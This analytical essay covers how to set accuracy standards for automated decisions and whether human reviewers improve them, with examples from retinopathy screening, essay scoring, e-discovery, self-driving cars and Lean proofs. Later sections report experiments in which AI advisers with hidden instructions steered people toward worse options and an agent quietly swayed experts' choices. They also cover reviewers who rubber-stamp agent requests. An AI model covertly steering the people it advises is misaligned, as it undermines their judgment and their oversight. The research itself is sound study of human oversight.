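Lobel (2024) goes further in *Automation Rights*, arguing that the law should sometimes require automation, and sometimes forbid people to intervene, where a machine has proved safer or more accurate. She objects to the double standard of critics who list a machine's failures without comparing them to people's. Her comparison would cover performance, access, opacity, how easily anyone can trace a failure, the prospects for improvement, and liability. She would also consider safety separately from jobs. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human safety operator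 in self-driving trucks. The governor vetoed both, and Lobel approves because a trucker who overrides the software could make the road less safe.

Lobel's best precedent comes from aviation. At cruising altitude, aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot holds the altitude. She calls this a humans-out-of-the-loop rule. But the pilots still watch the instruments and can disconnect the autopilot if turbulence requires it, so by the causal test they are on the loop. The precedent supports making the machine the default, which is a weaker conclusion than hers.

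Some of her other evidence is also weaker than it looks. She cites a US figure that human error accounts for 94% of serious crashes, but we can't infer from it how many crashes automation would prevent, because automated cars make mistakes too. She also credits COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, with reducing racial bias overall, although researchers have disputed its fairness for years.

A ban on overriding individual outputs makes sense if an organisation has recorded its overrides and found that they make results worse on average, and it has no way to pick out the helpful ones. Even then, somebody should be able to shut the whole system down, because those records come mostly from normal operation and provide little evidence about emergencies.

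### Five ways to set the level

The simplest standard is typical human performance. If the clinic's staff get 3% of requests wrong, a system that gets 2% wrong passes, provided the clinic measured both on the same requests. But typical performance may be bad. If ophthalmologists find a third of retinopathy cases, a test that matched them would miss two thirds of cases.

A stricter standard is the performance of a careful expert, since average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This standard is hard to measure because crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest. The Dutch vehicle authority uses a practical definition when assessing automated lane-keeping: a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners (*Automated vehicles*, Britain's Department for Transport, 2026).

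An organisation can also require the system to be at most a stated margin worse than present practice. Drug regulators choose such a margin by estimating how much better the standard treatment is than no treatment, then deciding how much of that benefit a new treatment may give up. Suppose renewing every request automatically would get 6% of the clinic's decisions wrong, and the staff get 3% wrong. The staff's judgment then lowers the error rate by three percentage points, and a margin of half a point gives up at most a sixth of that benefit.

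Margins can add up, though, if the clinic compares each new version of its system with the previous one. If it allows half a point every time, six replacements could use up all three points without any version failing its test. The clinic should compare every new version with the staff's original 3%.

A fixed threshold is a number set without reference to current practice. It suits a new service when there is nothing to compare it with, and it is easy to explain, but someone still has to justify the number.

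The last method derives the level from the cost of errors. The deferral rule does this for single cases, and the same calculation works for a whole system. With the earlier figures, the system costs less than the pharmacist if it gets fewer than 3% of decisions wrong at $500 a mistake, or fewer than 1.2% at $5,000. Because the clinic saves the pharmacist's time while patients suffer the errors, it will set the limit too high unless it counts their losses in full.

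Whether a system may run unchecked can depend on how the standard is set. A system that gets 2% of its output wrong beats typical staff, but fails a standard based on the cost of errors when each one costs $5,000.

### Why one average is not enough

Two systems that each get 2% of the clinic's decisions wrong can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. One might make 195 needless refusals and issue 5 harmful prescriptions a month, while the other makes 100 of each. Before testing, the clinic therefore sorts errors into severity classes by the harm they could do and sets a monthly limit for each class, such as 200 for errors that only inconvenience a patient, 20 for errors that could make someone ill, and 1 for errors that could put someone in hospital. Separate limits prevent a system from making up for a hospital admission by avoiding enough minor delays, which a single weighted score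 would allow.

The clinic might want to rule out some errors completely, such as giving penicillin to a patient whose record lists an allergy to it. Testing can't establish that this will never happen, because a rare failure could still occur after 10,000 clean results. It is safer to enforce the rule with separate, ordinary software that blocks any drug on the patient's allergy list, whatever the AI system outputs.

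A system can also meet an average standard while working badly for one group of people. Suppose the clinic's system gets 1% wrong on 9,000 requests from most patients and 11% wrong on 1,000 requests from patients with kidney disease. It makes 90 errors plus 110, or 2% overall, but the error rate for kidney patients is eleven times as high. A minimum standard for each subgroup would catch this. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, similarly warns that overall comparisons between automated cars and human drivers can mask important differences.

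However, a subgroup must include enough people for its results to be reliable. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex on their system's accuracy, but only 12 of the 819 patients they could fully analyse were Asian. The study could easily have missed a serious problem in a group that small.

### The fields of a standard, and a test for diabetic eye disease

A fidelity standard needs eight fields, and the trial by Abràmoff and colleagues filled in most of them. It enrolled 900 patients at ten American primary care sites in 2017 to test IDx-DR, a system that uses photographs of the retina to detect whether a patient has more than mild disease.

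| Field | What it settles | The retinopathy trial |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of output | What counts as one output | One result per patient, going by the worse eye |
| Reference answer | Which answer counts as right | The majority view of three expert readers, who had wider, three-dimensional photographs |
| Measure | How to score the output | Sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that the system flags) and specificity (the share without it that it clears) |
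| Threshold | The lowest acceptable score | Above 75% sensitivity and above 77.5% specificity |
| Confidence | How sure the evidence must make us | 97.5% for each measure |
| Operating conditions | Where the result applies | Adults with diabetes and no earlier retinopathy diagnosis, in primary care, with one model of camera and eye drops if necessary |
| Permitted share of referrals | How many cases the system may hand back | The system gave no result for 3.9% of patients |
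| Withdrawal trigger | What ends unchecked use | Outside the trial's scope, since it tested one fixed version |

The choice of reference answer can greatly change a system's score. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a validation in which IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another. A system can also match its reference closely and still be wrong, as when Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by an unlawful method.

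The researchers designed the trial to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less, but their goal, which they had discussed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), was 85%. The system found 173 of the 198 patients with the disease, for an estimated sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%). The estimate exceeded the 85% goal, as the paper reports, but the interval shows that the true sensitivity may be below 85%. The specificity was 90.7%, and its whole interval, from 88.3% to 92.7%, was above the 82.5% goal.

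IDx, the system's developer, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software and kept the results from IDx until the trial ended. Another 40 patients had no reference grading. When the researchers assumed the system was wrong about all of them, sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%, but both still met the set standard.

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system that could give a diagnosis without a clinician reading the images. Three such systems now have clearance, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. The newest, AEYE-DS, had a lower sensitivity goal than IDx-DR (82%) and a higher specificity goal (87%). *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports 93% sensitivity and 91% specificity in the system's first trial, with both confidence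 intervals entirely above the goals.

Good results haven't led to wide use. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, several of whom work for AEYE-DS's maker, estimate that the two earlier systems account for less than 0.1% of American screenings. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the IDx-DR maker's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using its system. Both figures could be right if most of those clinics rarely use it. The review also notes that the maker accepts liability by contract. This unusual arrangement keeps clinicians from being blamed for results they weren't asked to check.

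### Essays and agreement with human markers

An essay has no reference answer apart from the marks that people give it, so the usual standard for automated scoring is agreement with human markers. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set out the thresholds that the American testing company ETS used. The main measure is quadratic weighted kappa:

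κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²O(i,j) / Σ(i − j)²E(i,j)

Here O(i,j) is the share of essays that got mark i from the person and mark j from the machine, and E(i,j) is the share we would expect if the two sets of marks were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the formula squares the difference, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

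ETS required the machine's marks to agree with human marks at a kappa of at least 0.70, and no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human markers. The machine's average mark also had to be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average, and within 0.10 for each subgroup. The 0.70 threshold is based on a rule of thumb that the two sets of marks share half their variation at about this level.

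If a scoring engine agrees with human markers on ordinary essays, that doesn't establish that it can identify good writing. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, worked with students on a program that generated grammatical nonsense, and scoring engines gave its essays high marks. Human markers and the engine may agree because good essays tend to be long and use rare words, and they can stop agreeing once students learn which features raise the engine's scores.

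Texas began using an automated engine to score written answers in its state tests in the 2023–24 school year. The plan allowed for referring about a quarter of them to people for rescoring, which is a large share.

### Documents that no lawyer reads

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other requests, and a large company may have millions to search. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents, software learns from the labels and ranks the rest, and nobody reads the lowest-ranked ones. The usual measure is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the process finds.

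Human reviewers miss more relevant documents than many lawyers assumed. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared people reading every document with two of the best technology-assisted efforts in a research competition. Average recall, the share of relevant documents found, was 77% with the software and 59% without it.

To estimate recall, someone has to sample the documents left unread. Suppose lawyers read the 100,000 documents that the software ranks highest and find 40,000 relevant ones, leaving 900,000 unread. They then read a random 2,000 of the unread documents and find 20 relevant, or 1%. That suggests about 9,000 of the unread documents are relevant, so recall is about 40,000 out of 49,000, or 82%. Recall can be low even when a smaller percentage of the unread documents is relevant. If the lawyers had found only 2,000 relevant documents in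 the first set, and 0.2% of the unread documents were relevant, they would have missed about 1,800, and recall would be about 53%.

No statute sets the share of relevant documents that review software must find. In a 2012 Virginia case, *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, the party using the software proposed 75%. A 2018 protocol in a chicken price-fixing case treated 70–80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not as proof of one. It called for an expert to judge a mixed sample of 3,000 documents without knowing how they had been classified before. The sample included 2,000 documents that the software had excluded.

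American courts have accepted the method since 2012, but they haven't adopted anything like Lobel's duty to automate. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), Judge Andrew Peck, an early supporter of the method, refused to force the city to use it, even though he thought it would generally work better than the keyword searches the city preferred.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to become safer overall. This is a standard for full automation, because the Act counts a car as driving autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it to intervene immediately. The Act also ties each assessment to a location and circumstances, so a car might pass for motorways but not for city centres.

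The government's advisers had considered three levels: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. The draft principles of June 2026 set the standard at the careful driver. The Department for Transport argues that a higher standard would lack an agreed definition and delay cars that could already save lives. That argument is reasonable if careful drivers are much safer than average, but Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues found in *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* that the careful-driver standard also lacks a clear definition.

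The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show whether a car meets one, some police forces' crash records are unreliable, and crash figures are available only after the decision to authorise. The department's ten principles instead describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic laws and adapting to the weather. Under one principle, which works as a subgroup limit, cars should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

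The department assumes that a car that behaves like a careful driver will be as safe as one. This may be wrong, because automated cars may introduce different risks, as the department acknowledges. A car could pass every behavioural test and still have a software fault. The Act therefore requires the transport secretary to report each year on how the cars actually perform.

No car can get authorisation under the Act until Parliament approves the principles. The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final version to reach Parliament in 2027. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that Wayve's cars on Uber, London's first robotaxi service, have a human driver because their ordinary private hire licences require one. Popa adds that a separate permit route for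 driverless taxis opened in May but was still unused in September.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics allows a much stricter standard. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a proof precisely enough for a computer to check. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, tests every step against fixed logical rules and accepts the proof only if every step is valid. The threshold is therefore 100%, and nobody needs to read even a sample of the steps. The main technical risk is a bug in the kernel, which mathematicians can guard against by also running the proof through a checker that someone else wrote.

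Lean confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't confirm that the statement says what the mathematician meant. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing 1 by 0 also gives 0. Someone who translates a theorem without allowing for these conventions may write a statement that is false or trivially true. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) checked a widely used collection of 488 competition problems and found discrepancies between the formal and ordinary-language versions of more than half.

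A person still has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on. They should also run Lean's command for listing a proof's assumptions, which shows whether the author added an extra axiom or left a gap. AI systems now write Lean proofs of research-level theorems, and this division of labour suits these proofs well because a statement may take up a page when its proof runs to thousands of lines. It works less well in new areas of mathematics, where the definitions can be long and nobody has used them enough to notice a mistake.

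### Matching people on a test and matching them in use

Outside mathematics, a system can match people on a test and do worse in use. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had found 97% of cases on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points more than IDx-DR found in the trial. In *The Path to Validating AI Screening Systems*, Lu, Rajesh and colleagues compared seven commercial retinopathy systems and found sensitivities ranging from 51% to 86%.

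A system can perform well on the cases it analyses and still miss many patients overall. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of IDx-DR on 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre, without eye drops to widen their pupils. Among patients whose photographs the system could analyse, its sensitivity was 90.2%, slightly better than in the American trial. But it rejected the photographs of 25.5% of patients, and another 7.8% had no complete set to submit. Across all patients, it detected only 52.7% of those with more than mild disease.

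The share of disease detected depends on how the centre handles patients who get no result. Of the 313 patients with more than mild disease, the system flagged 165, cleared 18 and gave no result for 130. If staff send everyone without a result to an ophthalmologist, 295 of the 313 reach one, or 94%, but this means 900 referrals, more than half of all the patients. If staff treat no result as a negative result, nearly half of the disease goes undetected. A standard that gives only a sensitivity figure would allow either practice, so it also needs a limit on referrals and a rule for handling patients who get no result.

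The centre had also departed from the tested conditions. In the American trial, 23.6% of patients needed eye drops before the system could give a result, close to the share whose photographs it rejected in Germany. Chen and Chen (2026), in *From validation to public health impact*, add that poor photographs may be more common among older people and people with cataracts, so accuracy figures that exclude these photographs can hide an unequal service. They cite a review of 34 real-world studies in which retinopathy systems found 94% of cases among usable photographs. The systems often do well on the images they accept, and the losses occur elsewhere in the screening process.

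People may also do useful work that the test never measured. An ophthalmologist looking for retinopathy might notice signs of glaucoma, another cause of blindness. In the American trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR sent only 5 of them for further examination. The trial didn't count this as an error, because the system was looking for a different disease. Before removing a reviewer, an organisation should therefore watch what she does for a while, and either add any unmeasured tasks to the standard or give them to someone else.

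Supporters can reply that people also pass exams and then perform badly, and that an organisation can retest a machine whenever it likes. The clinic could run the system on its own requests for a few months while staff still made the decisions, then compare the system's decisions with theirs before letting it act. This would answer much of the objection for prescriptions, where pharmacists can usually agree afterwards on the right decision. It would help much less with asylum or parole, because officials disagree about what the right decision was and nobody learns what would have happened to the people they refused. A standard there would mostly measure agreement with past officials, including their mistakes.

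## Does a human reviewer improve the result?

A reviewer corrects some of a system's wrong outputs and makes some of its correct ones wrong. Whether review reduces errors overall depends on how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from correct ones and on how often the system is wrong.

### When review lowers the number of errors

Let e be the system's error rate, c the reviewer's catch rate and f the false override rate. For each output, the reviewer removes e·c errors on average and adds (1 − e)·f. Review lowers the total only if

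e·c > (1 − e)·f

Suppose the prescription clinic's pharmacist catches 60% of the wrong decisions and changes 1% of the right ones to wrong ones. The table shows how her review affects 10,000 decisions as the system improves.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors she removes | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 95 | 295 |
| 2% | 200 | 120 | 98 | 178 |
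| 1% | 100 | 60 | 99 | 139 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 30 | about 100 | about 120 |

The break-even error rate is f/(c + f), which is about 1.6% here. If the system's error rate is lower than that, the clinic makes fewer mistakes without her. She performs equally well in every row, but as the system improves, she has fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct decisions to wrongly overturn.

The condition can also be written as c/f > (1 − e)/e. At a 2% error rate, the pharmacist must be more than 49 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. This threshold rises to 99 times at a 1% error rate and 999 times at 0.1%.

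A high catch rate can therefore be a poor guide to a reviewer's value. A colleague who changes a decision only when she is certain might catch 40% of the errors and wrongly change 0.2% of the right decisions. If the system makes errors in 1% of 10,000 decisions, she would remove 40 errors and add about 20, leaving 80. That is fewer than the 139 that the first pharmacist leaves, even though the colleague misses more of the system's errors.

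Counting errors treats them all as equally bad and review as free. Let A be the average cost of the errors that the reviewer removes, B the average cost of those she adds, and r the cost of one review. Review is worth paying for if

e·c·A > (1 − e)·f·B + r

If each error costs $500 and each review costs $10, the first pharmacist's review is worth its cost only when the system gets more than 4.9% of decisions wrong. If the errors she adds are mostly needless refusals that cost $50 each, the threshold falls to 3.5%. For a blood thinner, where the system's errors cost $5,000 on average, it falls to 0.35%. At that rate she would still raise the number of errors from 35 to about 114 in every 10,000 decisions, but the clinic would accept nearly 100 minor errors to avoid 21 serious ones.

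These calculations hold the catch rate constant as the system improves, which probably overstates how many errors reviewers will catch. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. If pharmacists behave similarly, they will miss a larger share of the system's errors as those errors become rarer.

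LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026) describes a case in which review made the results worse, although the reviewer was another AI system rather than a human. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed programs that Claude had written. It fixed 3 of Claude's failures but broke 13 correct solutions, so the pass rate fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, while the cost more than doubled. These figures are consistent with a set of 116 tasks, 10 of which Claude had failed. If so, Codex fixed 30% of the failures and broke about 12% of the correct solutions. At those rates, its review would have raised the pass rate only if Claude had failed more than 29% of the tasks.

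### People, AI systems and the two together

Few organisations know their reviewers' catch rates and false override rates, but researchers have run hundreds of experiments that compare people working alone with people working with AI. Some of these also test the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is the largest attempt to pool the results, and the researchers used AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. It updates a 2024 meta-analysis by the same researchers, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, and includes only studies of generative AI.

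The differences are measured with Hedges' g, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.53 is a difference of 5.3 points. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 70% of the people without it.

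| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The first comparison is useful for deciding whether to give staff an AI tool. Deciding whether to add a reviewer to a system that could run alone requires comparing the person and the system together with the system alone. The second row is only partial evidence on this, because it compares the combination with whichever of the two performed better alone, and that was sometimes the person.

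The 2024 result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were better at the task. According to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), human-AI combinations tended to beat either one alone when people outperformed the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. A likely reason is that people who do a task better than the system can also tell which of its answers to reject.

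Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. They found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The people who did well may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, so it becomes less useful as models improve.

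In a 2024 trial of 50 doctors by Goh and colleagues, a language model did better alone than the doctors did. According to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with the model scored a median of 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. But the doctors decided how to use the model, so some may never have got its best answer. The trial is also a poor guide to how doctors would do with today's models.

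The figure of −0.35 rests on much less evidence than the figure of 0.53. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and they supplied 171 of the 1,955 effects. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these experiments may differ from the rest, for example because researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone on tasks it can complete alone. When they removed eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to −0.20. The comparison also slightly favours the better party, because it is picked after both scores are known and luck can decide which comes out ahead. Results varied enormously between experiments, so neither average can reliably predict what would happen at the clinic. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the 2024 analysis.

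Human-AI combinations did better, compared with both people alone and the better of the two, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. When both judge the same thing, someone has to choose between them whenever they disagree, and frequent wrong choices make the result worse. This problem mostly disappears if the system checks for drug interactions while the pharmacist rings patients to ask what they are actually taking, which also adds information the system lacks. However, the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for their many comparisons. They treat the finding as an idea to test.

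### What reviewers do with wrong answers

Review matters most when the system is wrong, and averages over whole tasks don't show what happens in those cases. Researchers usually study them by planting errors in the AI's advice.

In a 2023 experiment that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Before rating each image, the radiologists saw a category that they believed an AI product had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

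| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is a catch rate, and 100% minus the middle column is a false override rate. If 30% of suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists would get about 38% of the ratings wrong, which is worse than accepting every suggestion. The very experienced would get about 29% wrong, barely better than the suggestions alone. These estimates probably overstate the radiologists' errors, because experts often disagree about BI-RADS categories and not every override was a real mistake. Real screening software may also make different errors from the planted ones.

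Experience reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In an older study described by The Transmitter, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers with it than without it.

A trial in Pakistan tested whether bad AI advice misleads doctors even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly chose half the doctors to receive recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference that was 14 percentage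 points after adjustment. If the errors did not affect scores in the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in each case where they appeared.

The doctors could choose whether to use the advice. About 70% in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show that bad advice was worse than no advice. But in a study of 223 healthcare professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, incorrect advice lowered their accuracy below what they managed without help, while correct advice greatly improved their decisions.

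Asking people whether an AI helped them won't reveal whether it made their decisions worse. Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people an AI adviser for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle criticism at work. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote an option the researchers had designed to be worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight, yet at least three quarters of the people who used them called them helpful. These people were seeking advice rather than checking an output, so they may have been less wary than a reviewer would be.

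### Influence on questions with no right answer

Many professional decisions have several defensible answers. People usually assume that an expert who delegates to an agent still makes the decisions that matter (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, 2026). *Who's Aligned to Whom* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested that assumption with 50 professional analysts who specialise in estimating causes and effects.

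The analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, evaluating a farm advisory service for a fictional cooperative. They then recommended whether to extend it to all farms or close it. On the way, they had to make four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- whether to measure yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs;
- whether to compare farms' levels of output, with adjustments, or their changes over time;
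- whether to assess all member farms or only those that had enrolled;
- whether to count each farm equally or weight it by how much it produced.

For each choice, a coin flip decided which side the agent would argue for. It argued honestly, without falsifying data, and had instructions to switch sides if the data clearly supported the other one. The analysts did not know about the coin flips. They chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

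Afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter describes a similar pattern among estate agents, whose valuations followed a manipulated asking price as closely as students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents mostly denied it.

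The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent could therefore influence the conclusion without arguing for it.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, gives details that may explain this. The agent stated its view before the analyst did on 77% of the decisions, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts may have had no opinion to defend. But even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

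Both options were defensible, so this experiment measures influence, not how many errors the analysts would have caught. An analyst with no strong view may reasonably accept a sensible suggestion, and the agent may have improved the work in other ways. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. But people chose which group to join, so some of that gap may reflect differences between the people in each group.

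The result is more troubling for organisations that treat a signature as proof of independent judgment. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten teams using the same agent could therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation, when it came from the agent they shared. The agent the analysts used had instructions to argue for one side, and the analysts were new to farming, so the influence in ordinary work could well be smaller.

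### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A reviewer who can see why the system gave its answer should be able to spot a bad reason. But a persuasive explanation can also lead the reviewer to dismiss a justified doubt.

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that found more of the second effect. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened nearly 50 real submissions to MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. Some evaluators had no AI help, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each submission, and some saw the same recommendation with a written rationale. Four human experts provided the benchmark, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*.

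Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that AI recommendations without a rationale improved evaluators' decisions. Adding a rationale made evaluators follow the recommendations more often but did not make their decisions better. This increase was largest for recommendations to reject, so evaluators turned down more submissions that the experts would have advanced. The researchers conclude that evaluators read the rationale instead of checking the submission, and so overrode fewer bad recommendations. Wrong rejections are also harder to discover later than wrong approvals, because nobody sees what a rejected project would have achieved.

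*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result. Written explanations made people rely somewhat more on the AI's predictions but did not substantially change the accuracy of their decisions, however persuasive the explanations were.

Step-by-step reasoning from an AI model improved radiologists' diagnoses in one study. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases each, with images. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those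 who worked alone. The other two formats gave gains of 5.0 and 2.5 points, either of which could be due to chance.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their other figures give little support for this. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning adopted it 30.4% of the time. Those who saw little or no explanation adopted it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether any explanation they saw was correct. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases against 75%. When the researchers looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer made a significant difference, though this left fewer cases to compare. Much of the gain may therefore have come from better advice, or from radiologists trusting good advice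 more.

When the first diagnosis on the list of five was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63–80% of the time. This was surprising, since doctors routinely consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early, and a list ought to encourage doubt.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also found that showing doctors the model's reasoning did not undo the effect of a misleading answer on their diagnoses. But its estimate of that effect is extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio from about 7 to almost 7,000.

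In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, AI improved people's results over working alone by more when its output came with an explanation. This could be because explanations increase trust in advice that is usually right. A reviewer who trusts the system more will reject less correct output, which lowers the false override rate, but will also miss more errors, which lowers the catch rate. If the system is usually right, the final result can still improve. An organisation that wants explanations to help with checking should probably choose ones that the reviewer can test against something else, such as a line in the patient's record or a mark on the image.

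### Approving one request after another

People who use coding agents may face dozens of approval requests a day. The 97% approval rate among Claude Code users may reflect habit, as Anthropic inferred, but the rate alone isn't enough to show this.

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether a user reviews an agent's requests carefully. Suppose 2% of the requests are harmful. A user who blocks all of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones approves about 97% of requests, as does a user who reads nothing and refuses 3% at random. Telling these users apart requires knowing which requests were harmful, or planting some that are. It would also help to know whether users approve faster and block fewer harmful requests as the day goes on.

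Figures on how often people are present have the same weakness. Cosmic, a software vendor, cites Anthropic's estimate that 73% of agents' tool calls appear to have a human in the loop, but the estimate doesn't measure how many of those people read what they approved.

A small study of finished work gives more direct evidence that people miss agents' mistakes. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying data science experience used the same agent to complete a hiring test from a large American company, and described their thinking as they worked. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test, but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less. Measuring only the amount of work completed would have favored the people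 who checked least. Because the study had only 20 participants, and they chose how much to delegate, it can't establish how much of the difference came from delegating.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest way to reduce reviewers' deference to an AI system is to have them reach their own answer before they see the system's. In experiments described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, people who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more, and doctors were especially deferential when they saw its explanation first.

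At the clinic, the pharmacist would decide each request without seeing the system's decision, then recheck those where the two differed. If she gets 3% of requests wrong, the system gets 2% wrong, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 490 of the 10,000 requests and make the same mistake on about 6. In practice, both are likely to get the same unusual requests wrong, so they would share more errors than that. She would also have to do all the work the system was meant to save, so this method suits a small class of dangerous drugs better than the whole workload.

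Judging a case before seeing the AI's output doesn't fully protect a reviewer from its influence either. In Herdagdelen and colleagues' study, analysts often gave up a position they had already taken. Radiologists in the MASAI trial also read each image before turning on the program's marks, but the trial changed too many things at once to show whether reading first helped.

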